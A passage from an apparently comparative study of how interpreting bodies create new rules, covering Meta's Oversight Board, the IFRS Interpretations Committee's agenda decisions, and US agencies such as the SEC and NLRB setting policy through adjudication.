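When the Board reviews a removal, the charter directs it to pay particular attention to "human rights norms protecting free expression", but names no treaty or test. Starting with its first decisions in January 2021, the Board supplied a test from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that limits how governments may restrict speech.

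The test has three parts. *Legality* requires a rule to be clear enough that people can know in advance what it forbids and that those who enforce it have limited discretion. The restriction must have a *legitimate aim*, such as protecting other people's rights or public order. *Necessity and proportionality* require that the restriction serve that aim and that no milder measure would achieve it. The treaty binds states, so the Board relied on the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary framework under which companies are expected to respect the same rights. Facebook committed itself to those principles in a corporate policy published in March 2021, about two months after the Board began judging it by them.

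This standard lets the Board judge Meta's rules as well as interpret them. In a case under a rule against supporting terrorists, ordinary interpretation settles what the word "support" covers. With the legality test, the Board can also find that the rule is too vague to enforce fairly. The archive's panel would have done something similar if it had measured the camera rule against a national code for libraries that the trustees had never adopted.

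The charter gives the Board some basis for this, but its instruction on how to decide a case mentions only Meta's content policies and values. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* adds a third standard, the company's "human rights commitments". The Board also applies the test more widely than the charter's sentence about removals suggests, using it to explain why a post should come down as well as why one should stay up. CYRILLA's case note on a post that compared ethnic Serbs to rats reports that the Board found removal necessary to address severe hate speech.

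The three-part test is a new rule in the sense defined at the start, because the charter left the method open, later panels followed the test, and nobody amended the charter to include it. It is also the Board's most secure creation, because Meta could on its own cancel the Board's reading of a Community Standard, but would need a majority of the Board to agree to a charter amendment that excluded the human-rights test.

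### From a quotation to a definition

The Board's recommendations reach Meta's rules by a different path, which one of its first cases illustrates. In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotions instead of intellect. The user later said the post was a comment on Donald Trump's presidency. Facebook removed it under its policy on dangerous individuals and organizations, which banned praise and support for them. Moderators also had an instruction, which users could not see, to treat a quotation from a banned person as support unless the user made another purpose clear.

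The Board overturned the removal in January 2021. It found that the quotation did not endorse Nazi ideology and that comments from the user's friends were consistent with the user's explanation about Trump. On legality, it found that users could not have known about the unpublished instruction and that the public policy did not explain what "praise" or "support" meant.

The binding part of the decision required Facebook only to restore one post. The Board also recommended changes that would affect everyone. It said Facebook should define "praise", "support" and "representation" in the public policy, in line with its internal standards, and publish a list of the people and groups it had banned, or at least examples. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, reported in *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations* (2021) that the company had carried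 out the first rulings immediately and would act on 11 of the 17 recommendations that came with them.

Later in 2021 Facebook rewrote the policy. The new text defined praise to include speaking positively about a banned person or group, giving them a sense of achievement, or arguing that their violence was justified. The Oversight Board's table of recommendations lists the request for definitions as implemented, based on published information, although Meta claimed only partial implementation. Meta refused to publish the list of banned people and groups.

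So a dispute over one quotation changed the rules for every user, but Meta adopted the new sentence itself. The change was therefore an amendment that an interpreting body requested, rather than interpretive drift. The Board had also asked Facebook to publish definitions that moderators already used, so the change gave users more notice without necessarily altering which posts came down. The same is true of a later change to the rules on violent images, which, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), brought Meta's public wording into line with its guidance to reviewers.

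Other recommendations would change what people may post. In August 2026 the Board decided two cases about videos of sexual harassment on buses, one from India and one from Brazil. As NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta* reported, Meta had removed both under its policy on adult sexual exploitation, then restored them with age limits and warning screens after the Board intervened. The Board agreed that the videos raised awareness of harassment and should stay up. It also asked Meta to extend the policy's exception for such posts beyond unwanted sexual touching to other forms of sexual violence, and to add a similar exception to its nudity policy. If Meta agrees, posts that no one has yet appealed will be allowed.

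The Board can make general recommendations even when it upholds Meta's decision. In June 2026 it upheld a permanent ban on an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers that had repeatedly threatened a female journalist. It also recommended that Meta build a page where users can see their violations, penalties and options for appeal, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*. The Board did not need to propose this policy to decide the case.

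### How far a ruling reaches

Users post copies of the same video or image, so a ruling on one post would achieve little if every copy needed its own appeal. The charter therefore requires Meta to consider applying each decision to identical content with "parallel context". Suppose the Board allows one of the bus videos because its caption condemns harassment. Another user's copy is in a parallel context if it has a similar caption, but not if its caption mocks the woman.

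Meta decides which posts match one the Oversight Board has ruled on and whether it has the capacity to act on them, so it largely controls how broad a precedent becomes. It has no duty to act on posts that are merely similar. For those, the Board's bylaws only require Meta to be "informed by" the Board's decisions when it refines its policies.

Unlike WTO panels, Meta's moderators have little reason to follow the interpreting body directly. They follow the company's internal guidance, and Board members will never see most of their work. A Board decision therefore reaches them only after Meta has turned it into new guidance or adjusted its software. In practice, the charter's provision that earlier rulings be treated as highly persuasive applies only to the Board's own members.

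### The penalty that the Board refused to write

In its best-known case, the Board declined to fill a gap in Facebook's rules. Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, and referred the decision to the Board. In May the Board agreed that two of his posts had broken the rule against praising people engaged in violence and that Facebook had been right to restrict him. But an indefinite suspension with no criteria for lifting it was not among Facebook's published penalties, which were removing posts, suspending an account for a fixed time and disabling it permanently.

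The Board refused to set the length of the suspension itself and gave Facebook six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. It accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a penalty without a standard and then asking the Board to resolve the matter. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years and published a scale of penalties, from one month to two years, for public figures who break its rules during civil unrest.

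The refusal fits the charter, which gives the Board no express power to set the length of a suspension. It also fits the legality test, because Trump could not have known in January about a penalty that the Board invented in May. Returning the question ensured that Facebook wrote its own rule, but Trump had no more warning of the penalty it wrote in June. The Board also avoided choosing a former president's punishment, so it may have acted out of caution as well as principle.

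A refusal of this kind works only if the rule-maker can answer the question. Facebook took a month to answer, but the WTO's members failed to agree on zeroing despite years of negotiation, so the Appellate Body would have gained little by leaving the question to them.

### Who counts the recommendations

Meta and the Board both publish figures on what happens to the Board's recommendations. In the first quarter of 2021, Facebook counted 18 recommendations and said it was implementing 14 fully or in part, studying three and rejecting one. The total number of recommendations has since grown to more than 300.

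The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021, of which 74% are implemented, in progress or work that Meta says it already does. Turner (2026), in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by the end of 2025. Meta had committed to implementing 80% of these or to exploring whether it could, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

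Neither percentage measures the share of recommendations that Meta has carried out, because the Board's figure includes unfinished work and Meta's includes proposals that the company has only agreed to study. Meta's status list for the second half of 2025 marks 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, but it leaves out most of the 326, so it does not give an overall completion rate either.

The labels make comparison harder. In Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, "Implementing in Part" means that the company agrees with the overall aim and has done, or will do, related work, which could describe almost any response short of refusal. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* explains the Board's seven categories, which separate changes that published information confirms from changes that Meta only reports. The Board's reviewers also use internal Meta data.

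After an early case about an Instagram post on breast cancer symptoms, the Board asked Facebook to let people appeal to a human when software removed their posts for nudity. Facebook said it had fully implemented this but made an exception for when it was short of reviewers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Facebook Oversight Board Is Making Good Decisions but Does It Matter*. The Board has since tried to ask for one change at a time and to state what would count as making it.

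### When Meta rewrote the rules

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced broad changes to the company's content rules and how it enforced them. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that Meta dropped its bans on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". Meta stopped scanning automatically for less severe violations. It ended its American fact-checking program, in which outside organizations assessed posts, and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Zuckerberg blamed the old system for "too many mistakes and too much censorship" but gave no error rates.

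Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. The charter did not require it to. The Board responded in April with case decisions and 17 recommendations. It judged that Meta had replaced the fact-checkers "hastily", according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025). BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reported that the Board also asked Meta to examine whether the changes might do more harm in countries at war or in crisis, and to publish results on Community Notes every six months.

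This is what the model of overruling predicts for a single rule-maker that can easily change the text. Meta could weaken the Board's precedents by rewriting the policies they applied, instead of reversing them one by one. An earlier decision is highly persuasive only if the applicable policies are substantially similar. The change in scanning bypassed the Board altogether, because the Board can decide that a rule forbids a post but cannot make Meta's software search for similar posts.

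Rewriting its hate-speech policy gave Meta the final word on the text, but the Board could still interpret that text in ways the company disliked. In one 2026 case, a deepfake video showed a Scottish Labour councillor accusing refugees of sexual violence. Meta left it up, partly because it thought the accusation covered only some refugees. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) announced that the video was hate speech and that Meta had to remove it. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* reported that a majority read the accusation as aimed at refugees as a group. A minority saw the video as an attack on the views attributed to the politician and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech.

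### Advice on Community Notes

Meta consulted the Board before taking Community Notes abroad, but it asked a narrow question, which the Board published in *Board to Review Meta’s Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2025). Meta wanted to know which factors should lead it to leave a country out, and how to weigh them at scale. It did not ask whether to expand the program or whether to keep its fact-checkers.

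Meta's past conduct suggested that the answer might matter. According to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)* (2025), the company had earlier relaxed its COVID-19 misinformation rules after an advisory opinion, although it was not required to.

The Board's opinion of March 2026 advised Meta to leave out, or treat with great caution, countries with repressive governments, armed conflict, high-risk elections or a history of organized disinformation. The Board also went beyond the question by doubting that notes could become Meta's main answer to misinformation, because they appear late, reach few users and depend on reliable information from elsewhere (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

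The rating method was another concern. The software looks for notes that people with opposing views both find helpful, and it uses past ratings to work out who disagrees. But the strongest division in those ratings may be over a football player or a meme rather than politics. Supporters of rival teams could then count as people with opposing views when they agree on a misleading note about an election.

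Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it already tracked many of the recommended factors. On 9 September 2026 it announced tests in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* described the tests as a step towards replacing professional fact-checkers there, with no date for the change.

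The next day, the Oversight Board (2026) responded that its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of those countries, without naming them. It credited Meta with testing before a full launch, as the Board had advised. But it had not received the first report it requested on how Meta would choose countries, and it wanted to see results from the United States before any expansion. It also noted that Meta had told the Board that notes and fact-checking serve two distinct purposes, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for one to replace the other. So far Meta has followed the Board's advice on how to introduce notes more readily than advice that would limit where it introduces them.

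### Too much power or too little

The argument that the Board exceeds its role starts with the test it takes from a treaty written to restrain governments. Facebook users accept Meta's terms, which do not include that treaty. A private company can reasonably forbid speech that a state must allow, because users can go elsewhere. If the Board still requires Meta's rules to be necessary and proportionate, it substitutes its judgment for that of the company, which the charter left in charge of the rules. The Board's general recommendations strengthen this objection, because some propose policies that have little to do with the outcome of the case.

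The objection accurately describes what the Board does, but the harm is hard to find. Meta accepted human-rights principles for itself in 2021, and it can decline any recommendation. The Board also hasn't enlarged its own jurisdiction by interpretation, whereas the Appellate Body did so when it let adjudicators stay on after their terms. The June 2025 bylaws still listed profiles among the things users might be able to bring to the Board in the future. Meta then allowed a review of how it disables accounts, and by December 2026 the Board had taken up a case about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

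More critics complain that the Board is too weak. Jan Penfrat of the campaign group European Digital Rights told AFP, in the report that Dawn carried, that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster", with the power to change how Meta's platforms work. Writing about content moderation in general, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that reviewing individual posts after the fact misses the earlier choices about design and enforcement that determine what happens to most of them. One such choice was to end automatic scanning for lesser violations, which no appeal about a single post could have prevented.

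Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, think that much of the skepticism about the Board comes from comparing it with domestic courts, which work within a stable legal system that has checks and balances and can enforce their judgments. They compare it instead with international human rights tribunals, which face similar challenges. This comparison explains why the Board puts so much effort into giving reasons, publishing advice and tracking compliance, since it cannot force Meta to address the wider problem behind a case. The comparison is weaker for rulemaking, because Meta can rewrite its Community Standards after losing a case, while no single government can rewrite a human rights treaty.

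The dispute is partly about what the Board is for. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* notes that some commentators want it to give individual users redress, while others want it to reduce Meta's effects on human rights or to host negotiations over the rules for online speech. The Board provides very little redress. It has done better at getting Meta to publish and explain its rules, which Meta has usually had little to lose by agreeing to do.

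Meta also pays for the Board. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added an undisclosed sum to keep the Board running through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). The bylaws make each grant irrevocable, so Meta cannot take money back over an unwelcome ruling, but it can decide not to give more.

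## The committee that interprets international accounting standards

Meta can rewrite a rule after the Oversight Board has interpreted it, and the WTO's members had the power to overrule an interpretation, though they appear never to have used it. The body that sets international accounting standards can intervene earlier. It sees its committee's interpretations before they are published, and a minority of its members can block an interpretation.

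The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the IFRS Accounting Standards, which companies in many countries follow when they report their profits, assets and debts. These standards are the governing policy. The IFRS Interpretations Committee answers questions about how they apply to particular transactions, and anyone can send it a question. The board and the committee both belong to the non-profit IFRS Foundation, whose trustees appoint the committee's 14 voting members.

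The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2020) makes official rule changes slow. To amend a standard, the IASB must publish a draft, normally allow at least 120 days for comment, and get votes in favor from nine of its 14 members. An abstention counts as a vote against. The committee can draft a formal Interpretation, which adds requirements and becomes part of the standards, but nine IASB members must vote for that too.

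### A refusal that comes with instructions

Before starting a rule-making project, the committee asks whether the problem is widespread and material, whether solving it requires new or changed requirements, and whether the problem is narrow enough to solve efficiently. If any answer is no, the committee publishes an *agenda decision*, a notice explaining why it will not add a project to the work plan.

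Often the reason is that the existing standards give companies "an adequate basis" for working out the answer. The committee then usually works out the answer for them in added explanatory material. The archive's panel would do something similar if it announced that the camera rule needed no amendment and then explained over two pages which devices count as cameras.

| | Amendment to a standard | Formal Interpretation | Agenda decision |
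|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | None needed | No more than four members against | Simple majority of those present |
| Usual time for comment | At least 120 days | At least 90 days | 60 days |
| IASB's part | Nine of 14 vote in favor | Nine of 14 vote in favor | Publication goes ahead unless four object |
| When companies must comply | From a date in the text | From a date in the text | After "sufficient time" |

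### What it costs to set up cloud software

The April 2021 agenda decision on cloud software had a large effect for a refusal to take up a question. Many companies pay a subscription to use software that stays on the supplier's computers. They may also pay to configure it, by choosing settings, or to customize it, by changing or adding code. If a company can treat the cost of this work as an asset, it spreads the cost over several years; otherwise, the cost reduces profit much sooner.

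The committee had decided in March 2019 that the subscription itself is usually a service, not an asset. According to the accounting firm BDO, some companies had still continued to record the set-up costs as assets. Grant Thornton's *Configuration or customization costs in a cloud computing arrangement* reports that accounting practice had come to differ significantly.

The decision appears in the IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Compilation of Agenda Decisions* (2021). The committee first asked whether the customer has an asset. Under IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, a company must control something for it to count as an asset, which means the company can obtain the benefits and keep others from them. The supplier controls cloud software, so the committee concluded that a customer who pays to configure or customize it often has no asset. The customer may have one if the work produces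 additional code that the customer controls.

It then asked when a customer without an asset must record the expense. IAS 38 requires this when the customer receives the service, but, as the committee acknowledged, it has no requirements for identifying which service that is. Another standard, IAS 8, tells companies in this position to look at requirements on similar issues. The committee chose IFRS 15, which suppliers use to record their revenue, and borrowed its test of whether a service is "distinct" from the rest of a contract. The answer then depends on who does the work:

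- If an outside contractor configures the software, the customer records the expense as the contractor does the work.
- If the software supplier does it as a distinct service, the customer also records the expense as the work is done.
- If the supplier's work is not distinct from access to the software, the customer spreads the expense over the contract.

For example, a company might sign a five-year contract for payroll software in July 2019 and pay a consultant $10 million to configure it. If it recorded the payment as an asset and charged $2 million a year against profit, it would still have an asset of $6 million on 30 June 2021. If the consultant finished in the first year, the agenda decision makes the whole $10 million an expense of that year. The company would have to write off the remaining $6 million and, leaving tax aside, cut its reported profit for the first year by $8 million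 and raise the second year's by $2 million. But if the software supplier had done the work and it was not distinct from access to the software, the company would still spread the cost over five years, and the $6 million would remain on its balance sheet as a prepayment.

BDO warned that many companies might have to remove these costs from their accounts for 30 June 2021, about two months after the decision was published, and restate the previous year. Deloitte, another accounting firm, noted in *A Closer Look* (2021) that the change could reduce a year's profit. Mullins found in *The impact of IFRIC's agenda decision on cloud computing costs* that the effect on some companies was bigger than expected. Grant Thornton told British clients that the decision had created no new accounting guidance, but compared applying it to the "implementation of other new accounting standards". It also found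 some companies applying the decision to all their IT-related intangible assets, well beyond the cases the committee had considered.

By the test used so far, the committee's rule on timing is a better candidate for a new rule than its answer on whether the customer has an asset. The answer about the asset was closer to ordinary application, because the committee could rely on a definition of control that was already in the text. On timing, IAS 8 only told companies to "refer to, and consider the applicability of" similar requirements, which left them to choose and apply an analogy. After April 2021 they had one analogy and a set of results. Although a defender can say that IAS 8 is itself part of the text, it also needs interpreting, as Hart noted of rules about interpretation.

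### A limit that makes the decisions binding

The handbook's main safeguard is a statement that agenda decisions "cannot add or change requirements" in the standards. It resembles the WTO rule that adjudicators may not add to members' obligations, but in accounting the statement is also the reason companies have to follow agenda decisions. If an agenda decision only explains what a standard already requires, a company that ignores it is breaking the standard.

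Until 2020, the handbook described the explanatory material in agenda decisions as "helpful, informative and persuasive". When the foundation consulted on revising the handbook in 2019, respondents pointed out that accounting firms and regulators often treated agenda decisions as mandatory. Some feared that the old phrase invited companies to ignore the decisions, while others wanted the handbook to state that they were optional. In the *Due Process Handbook Review* (2019), IFRS Foundation staff agreed with the first group and advised that a company that does not follow an applicable agenda decision "is not applying IFRS Standards".

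The revised handbook accordingly requires companies to apply the standards "reflecting the explanatory material". In a presentation, the IASB more bluntly called accounting that does not align with an agenda decision "not IFRS". In INTHEBLACK's *Clarifying compliance IFRIC agenda decisions*, the reporting expert David Hardidge described such a decision as a "mini-interpretation" that is mandatory by implication. The statement that the committee cannot make rules therefore does little to stop it from making them. Critics can cite the statement when they object, but the committee is the first to decide whether they are right.

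### Comments, and who has to be persuaded

Companies and auditors can make that objection during public comment, before a decision is final. The committee publishes a tentative version, normally takes comments for 60 days, and can then confirm it, revise it or reconsider whether the standards need changing.

The committee received 19 letters on the cloud software decision. Five agreed with its analysis. Many of the critics wanted a rule-making project because they thought the standards did not give companies an adequate basis for an answer. The committee clarified some wording but kept its conclusions, and 13 of its 14 members voted to finalize them, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Configuration or Customisation Costs in a Cloud Computing Arrangement (IAS 38)* (2021). The letters may overstate the opposition, since people who dislike a result have more reason to write, but they are evidence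 that informed readers did not all find the answer in the text of the standards.

Some respondents to the 2019 consultation argued more generally that if competent people read a standard differently, that alone shows the standard is inadequate and needs amending. The staff replied that every amendment imposes costs around the world, and that the committee considers why the readings differ before it decides. The reply is partly fair, since people can misread a clear text. But an agenda decision needs fewer votes and less time than a formal Interpretation, so the committee has a practical reason to find the text clear enough.

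Other respondents asked the committee to consider whether the accounting it was about to describe would be useful to investors. The IFRS Foundation refused because this could amount to setting standards without the proper procedure, according to its *Amendments to the Due Process Handbook* (2020). This restraint is stricter than any on Meta's Oversight Board, which judges whether a policy is proportionate as well as what it covers. The committee may therefore have to publish a reading that it thinks has poor results. It can then report the problem to the IASB, as it did in 2021 when it passed on complaints that IAS 38 was badly suited to digital assets.

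### The IASB's chance to object

Before 2020, the IASB had no formal part in finalizing an agenda decision. The committee could publish one by a simple majority of the members present, and its quorum was ten, so six votes could be enough. A late 2019 decision on how to determine the length of certain leases drew attention to this voting rule. Mazars' *Beyond the GAAP no.139* (2019) questioned a procedure in which the committee could find a standard adequate when almost half its expert members disagreed.

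The foundation's staff considered raising the committee's threshold by one vote, but preferred an independent check by the IASB, the body responsible for the standards. Since the 2020 revision, the committee has had to submit each finished agenda decision to a public IASB meeting. IASB members are asked whether they object to the decision not to start a rule-making project, and whether they object to the conclusion that the agenda decision adds or changes no requirements. If four or more object, the committee cannot publish the agenda decision and the IASB decides what to do next. The staff took the threshold of four from the procedure for draft Interpretations, and estimated that the extra step would have delayed the previous year's decisions by about four weeks on average.

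IAS Plus' *Maintenance and consistent application* records that the IASB did not discuss the cloud software decision and that nobody objected to it. The IASB also allowed a decision about a wind farm that December, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Economic Benefits from Use of a Windfarm (IFRS 16)*. The IASB's check may still constrain the committee. Some IASB members attend the committee's meetings, so the committee can learn of serious opposition early and avoid a reading that four IASB members would block.

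### Time to comply

Unlike an amendment, an agenda decision has no effective date. The handbook instead entitles a company to "sufficient time" to work out whether it must change its accounting and to make any change. How much time is sufficient depends on the company's circumstances, though the company must act "on a timely basis". A few respondents, including a group of regulators, had wanted companies to apply agenda decisions immediately unless this was impracticable.

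Giving companies time to adjust fits awkwardly with the claim that nothing has changed. If the standard always required the new treatment, companies that did something else were in error and should not need the time. In its 2019 draft, the foundation tried to avoid this implication by calling the explanatory material "new information". Respondents asked how the material could contain new information without adding to the requirements. The foundation changed the phrase to "additional insights" and maintained that the material only combines existing requirements in a way that may change how a company understands them.

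The new phrase does not remove the difficulty, but the policy behind it is sensible. Companies had read the standards differently in good faith, and making them announce past errors would have been harsh. In practice, they received much of the protection people usually get when a rule changes.

### What the 2026 revision kept

The IFRS Foundation published a new edition of its *Due Process Handbook* (2026) on 30 April 2026 (DRSC, 2026). It keeps the ban on adding requirements, the 60-day comment period, the threshold of four objections and the allowance of sufficient time. Some respondents complained that the threshold for amending a standard still seemed very high. The Foundation replied that most such suggestions went beyond the scope of the revision (*Amendments to the Due Process Handbook*, 2026).

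According to the new edition, when the IASB replaces a standard, an agenda decision based on it is withdrawn if the IASB changes or removes the relevant requirements, and kept with new references if it carries them forward unchanged. BDO's *IFRS Foundation publishes its 14th Compilation of Agenda Decisions* lists six older decisions that now refer to IFRS 18 instead of IAS 1. The foundation updated them ahead of IFRS 18 taking effect, according to Forvis Mazars' *Fourteenth compilation of IFRS IC agenda decisions published* (2026). These decisions are therefore set to outlast the standard they were written to explain, which is a good sign that they work as precedents.

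### Consent by silence

New rules can still form under these safeguards, but the IASB is involved. The procedure ensures that the board notices the committee's rulings, as the model of overruling in the first section assumed a rule-maker would. Under it, four of the board's 14 members can block an agenda decision, whereas defeating an amendment takes six, because an amendment needs nine votes.

These numbers overstate the IASB's consent, because failing to object is weaker evidence of support than voting for the same rule would be. A member who does nothing counts as opposed when the IASB amends a standard, but as satisfied when it reviews an agenda decision. The staff also designed the review so that the IASB would not debate the technical analysis or the wording. A member who accepts the committee's reading of the standard but thinks the resulting accounting is bad has little basis for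 objecting under the two questions.

IASB members can block a reading more easily before it is published than they can reverse it later by amending the standard. Blocking takes four votes and an amendment takes nine, so five members who dislike a reading could stop its publication but would need four more votes to reverse it afterward.

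## American agencies that make rules by deciding cases

The accounting committee has to maintain that its decisions add nothing to the standards, but since 1947 the Supreme Court has let American federal agencies announce new policy while deciding a case and apply it to the parties in that case.

An agency's governing policy is a statute passed by Congress, which often writes in broad terms and gives the agency two ways to fill in the details. One is *rulemaking*. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed regulation, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final version with an explanation. The regulation normally applies only from a future date. The other way is *adjudication*, in which the agency hears a dispute or an application and issues an order to the parties. Other people then read the agency's reasons as a guide to what it will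 do next.

### A new standard for stock already bought

*SEC v. Chenery* (1947) concerned the reorganization of a utility company, Federal Water Service Corporation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had to approve the reorganization under a 1935 statute. While the SEC considered successive plans, the company's managers bought preferred stock on the open market that would have become over 10% of the new company's common stock. They admitted that they wanted to protect their position, and nobody accused them of fraud. No law or regulation prohibited the purchases, but the SEC insisted that the managers surrender the shares at cost plus a modest return, while other holders could convert theirs into new stock.

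If a manager had paid $40 for a share that converted into stock worth $60, the manager would receive $43.20, which is the purchase price plus two years of simple interest at 4% a year. An outside buyer could keep the full $60, so the manager would lose $16.80 by comparison.

The Supreme Court rejected the SEC's order in 1943 because the SEC said it was applying principles from earlier court decisions, but those decisions did not support the order. The SEC then reached the same result for a different reason. It argued that managers who buy stock during a reorganization are tempted and able to push its price down, so letting them profit would not meet the statute's "fair and equitable" standard.

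This time the Supreme Court upheld the order. The managers had argued that the SEC could ban such profits only through a general rule for future cases. The Court agreed that agencies should fill gaps by rulemaking "as much as possible". But it left the choice of method mainly to the agency, reasoning that an agency may not foresee a problem, may know too little to settle on a firm rule, or may face situations too varied for a general rule.

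Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, mocked the Court for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem the agency had never met before. His criticism was partly rhetorical, since the SEC knew a good deal about reorganizations in general. His other objection, that managers could not tell which future purchases would cost them their profits, is harder to answer. The SEC had declined to ban such purchases outright, saying that no single rule would be fair in every case.

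Lawyers generally cite *Chenery* as letting agencies choose freely between rulemaking and adjudication. Lawson and Postell (2024) call this a serious overreading of an opinion that only four Justices joined, and think the constitutional problems justify a strong presumption against agencies making law through adjudication. Their reading has some support, because the Court wrote in *Chenery* that agencies should fill gaps in a statute through rulemaking "as much as possible." But the Court took the broader view again in 1974.

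### When an old reading becomes part of the statute

The 1974 case involved the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which supervises union elections and decides complaints of unfair treatment by employers and unions. The President appoints its five members to staggered five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. In an election among the 25 buyers in the purchasing department of an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York, 15 voted for a union. The company refused to bargain, saying the buyers were "managerial employees" and the National Labor Relations Act didn't cover them. The Board said the Act covered managers too, unless joining a union would create a conflict of interest in labor relations.

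In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Co.*, Justice Powell's opinion for the Court rejected the Board's new reading of the statute. The Board had excluded managers from the statute's coverage for decades, and Congress had amended the statute in 1947 and 1959 without changing that practice. The Court took this as evidence that Congress meant to exclude managers, so the Board could no longer abandon its own precedents excluding them.

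But the Court let the Board decide through adjudication whether these buyers were managers, even if the answer contradicted its earlier decisions about buyers. Buyers' duties varied so much between companies that a general rule might be of little use. Powell added that adjudication could sometimes be an abuse of discretion, without saying exactly when.

### Changing the rule after the fact

When an agency settles an open question by deciding a case, it applies the new rule to past conduct, which can be unfair to the people involved. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Chenery*, but required weighing the unfairness against the harm of a result that would defeat the statute's purpose. The agency has an advantage in that comparison because courts give weight to its view of what the purpose requires.

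People have a stronger objection to a new rule when they relied on an earlier ruling. The managers in *Chenery* acted when no rule existed, but an employer who follows a Board decision is doing what the Board has said is lawful. Powell noted that the buyers' case involved no fines or damages, and no new liability for past acts done in good-faith reliance on the Board. In 1972 the federal appeals court in Washington had listed several factors to consider, including whether the new rule departs abruptly from settled practice, how far the party relied on the old rule, and how heavy a burden the change imposes.

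An agency could avoid the problem by announcing a rule in one case and applying it only in later ones. This is the fairest way to introduce a rule by adjudication, but it is also the most open to the charge that the agency is legislating. The Board tried it in 1966, when it required employers to give unions a list of eligible voters' names and addresses, but only in future elections. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), six of the nine Supreme Court Justices thought the Board should have used rulemaking for such a requirement. The Court still enforced it against Wyman-Gordon because the Board had also ordered that company to provide a list.

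### Four answers about student assistants

The National Labor Relations Act says that "employee" shall include "any employee", then lists exceptions such as farm workers and supervisors. It does not mention students. Universities pay many graduate students to teach classes or help with research, often as part of their training. National Law Review's *The Fight Over Columbia Heads West* traces how the Board has classified these assistants at private universities:

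| Decision | Are student assistants employees? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adelphi University, 1972 | No | They are primarily students |
| New York University, 2000 | Yes | They do paid work under the university's direction |
| Brown University, 2004 | No | Their relationship with the university is primarily educational |
| Columbia University, 2016 | Yes | Paid work counts even when it is connected with their studies |

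Each reversal meets the test for a new rule because the statute's unchanged definition left the question open, regional officials applied the answer to other universities, and Congress did not vote on it.

Changes in the Board's membership explain much of the pattern. Boutilier (2004), in *No Deal*, reports that the Brown decision split 3–2 along party lines, with Republican appointees in the majority. Under President Obama, the Board reversed that decision 3–1. But party does not explain everything, because a Republican member had agreed with the result in the New York University case.

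Both sides could claim to be restoring the law. Battista told senators that Brown returned to well-established precedent (*Testimony of Robert J. Battista Chairman, National Labor Relations Board*). In 2016 the NLRB announced that its majority believed Brown had deprived a whole category of workers of the Act's protection. Following precedent could not settle the disagreement, because each side could choose which earlier decisions to treat as mistakes.

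The reversals had practical effects. New York University had signed a contract with its graduate assistants' union, but after the Brown decision the university declined to negotiate a new one when the contract expired in 2005.

Congress could settle the matter by amending the definition, as it did for foremen. The Board had recognized foremen as employees in 1945, and the Supreme Court upheld that reading in March 1947, but Congress excluded supervisors a few months later. It has not passed a similar amendment about student assistants. An ordinary bill needs the support of the House, the Senate and the President, so under the model of overruling, the Board can choose either answer as long as one of the three prefers it. The President can change the Board's answer more easily by appointing new members than by persuading Congress to amend the Act.

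The Board could also have written a regulation. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which studies how agencies work, observed that the Board had steadfastly relied on adjudication, although Congress had empowered it both to write regulations and to decide cases more than half a century earlier. In 2019 the Board proposed a regulation excluding student assistants, but it withdrew the proposal in 2021. A final regulation would have been harder to undo because the next majority would have needed another round of public comment.

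### Waiting for the right case

Starting in 2025, the Board could not set precedents for about a year because President Trump had removed a member, Gwynne Wilcox, and left it without a quorum. Two Republican appointees restored the quorum in January 2026, but they could not overrule earlier decisions on their own because that traditionally takes three votes. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) reports that they added footnotes to their decisions naming precedents they wanted to revisit. The Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, in August.

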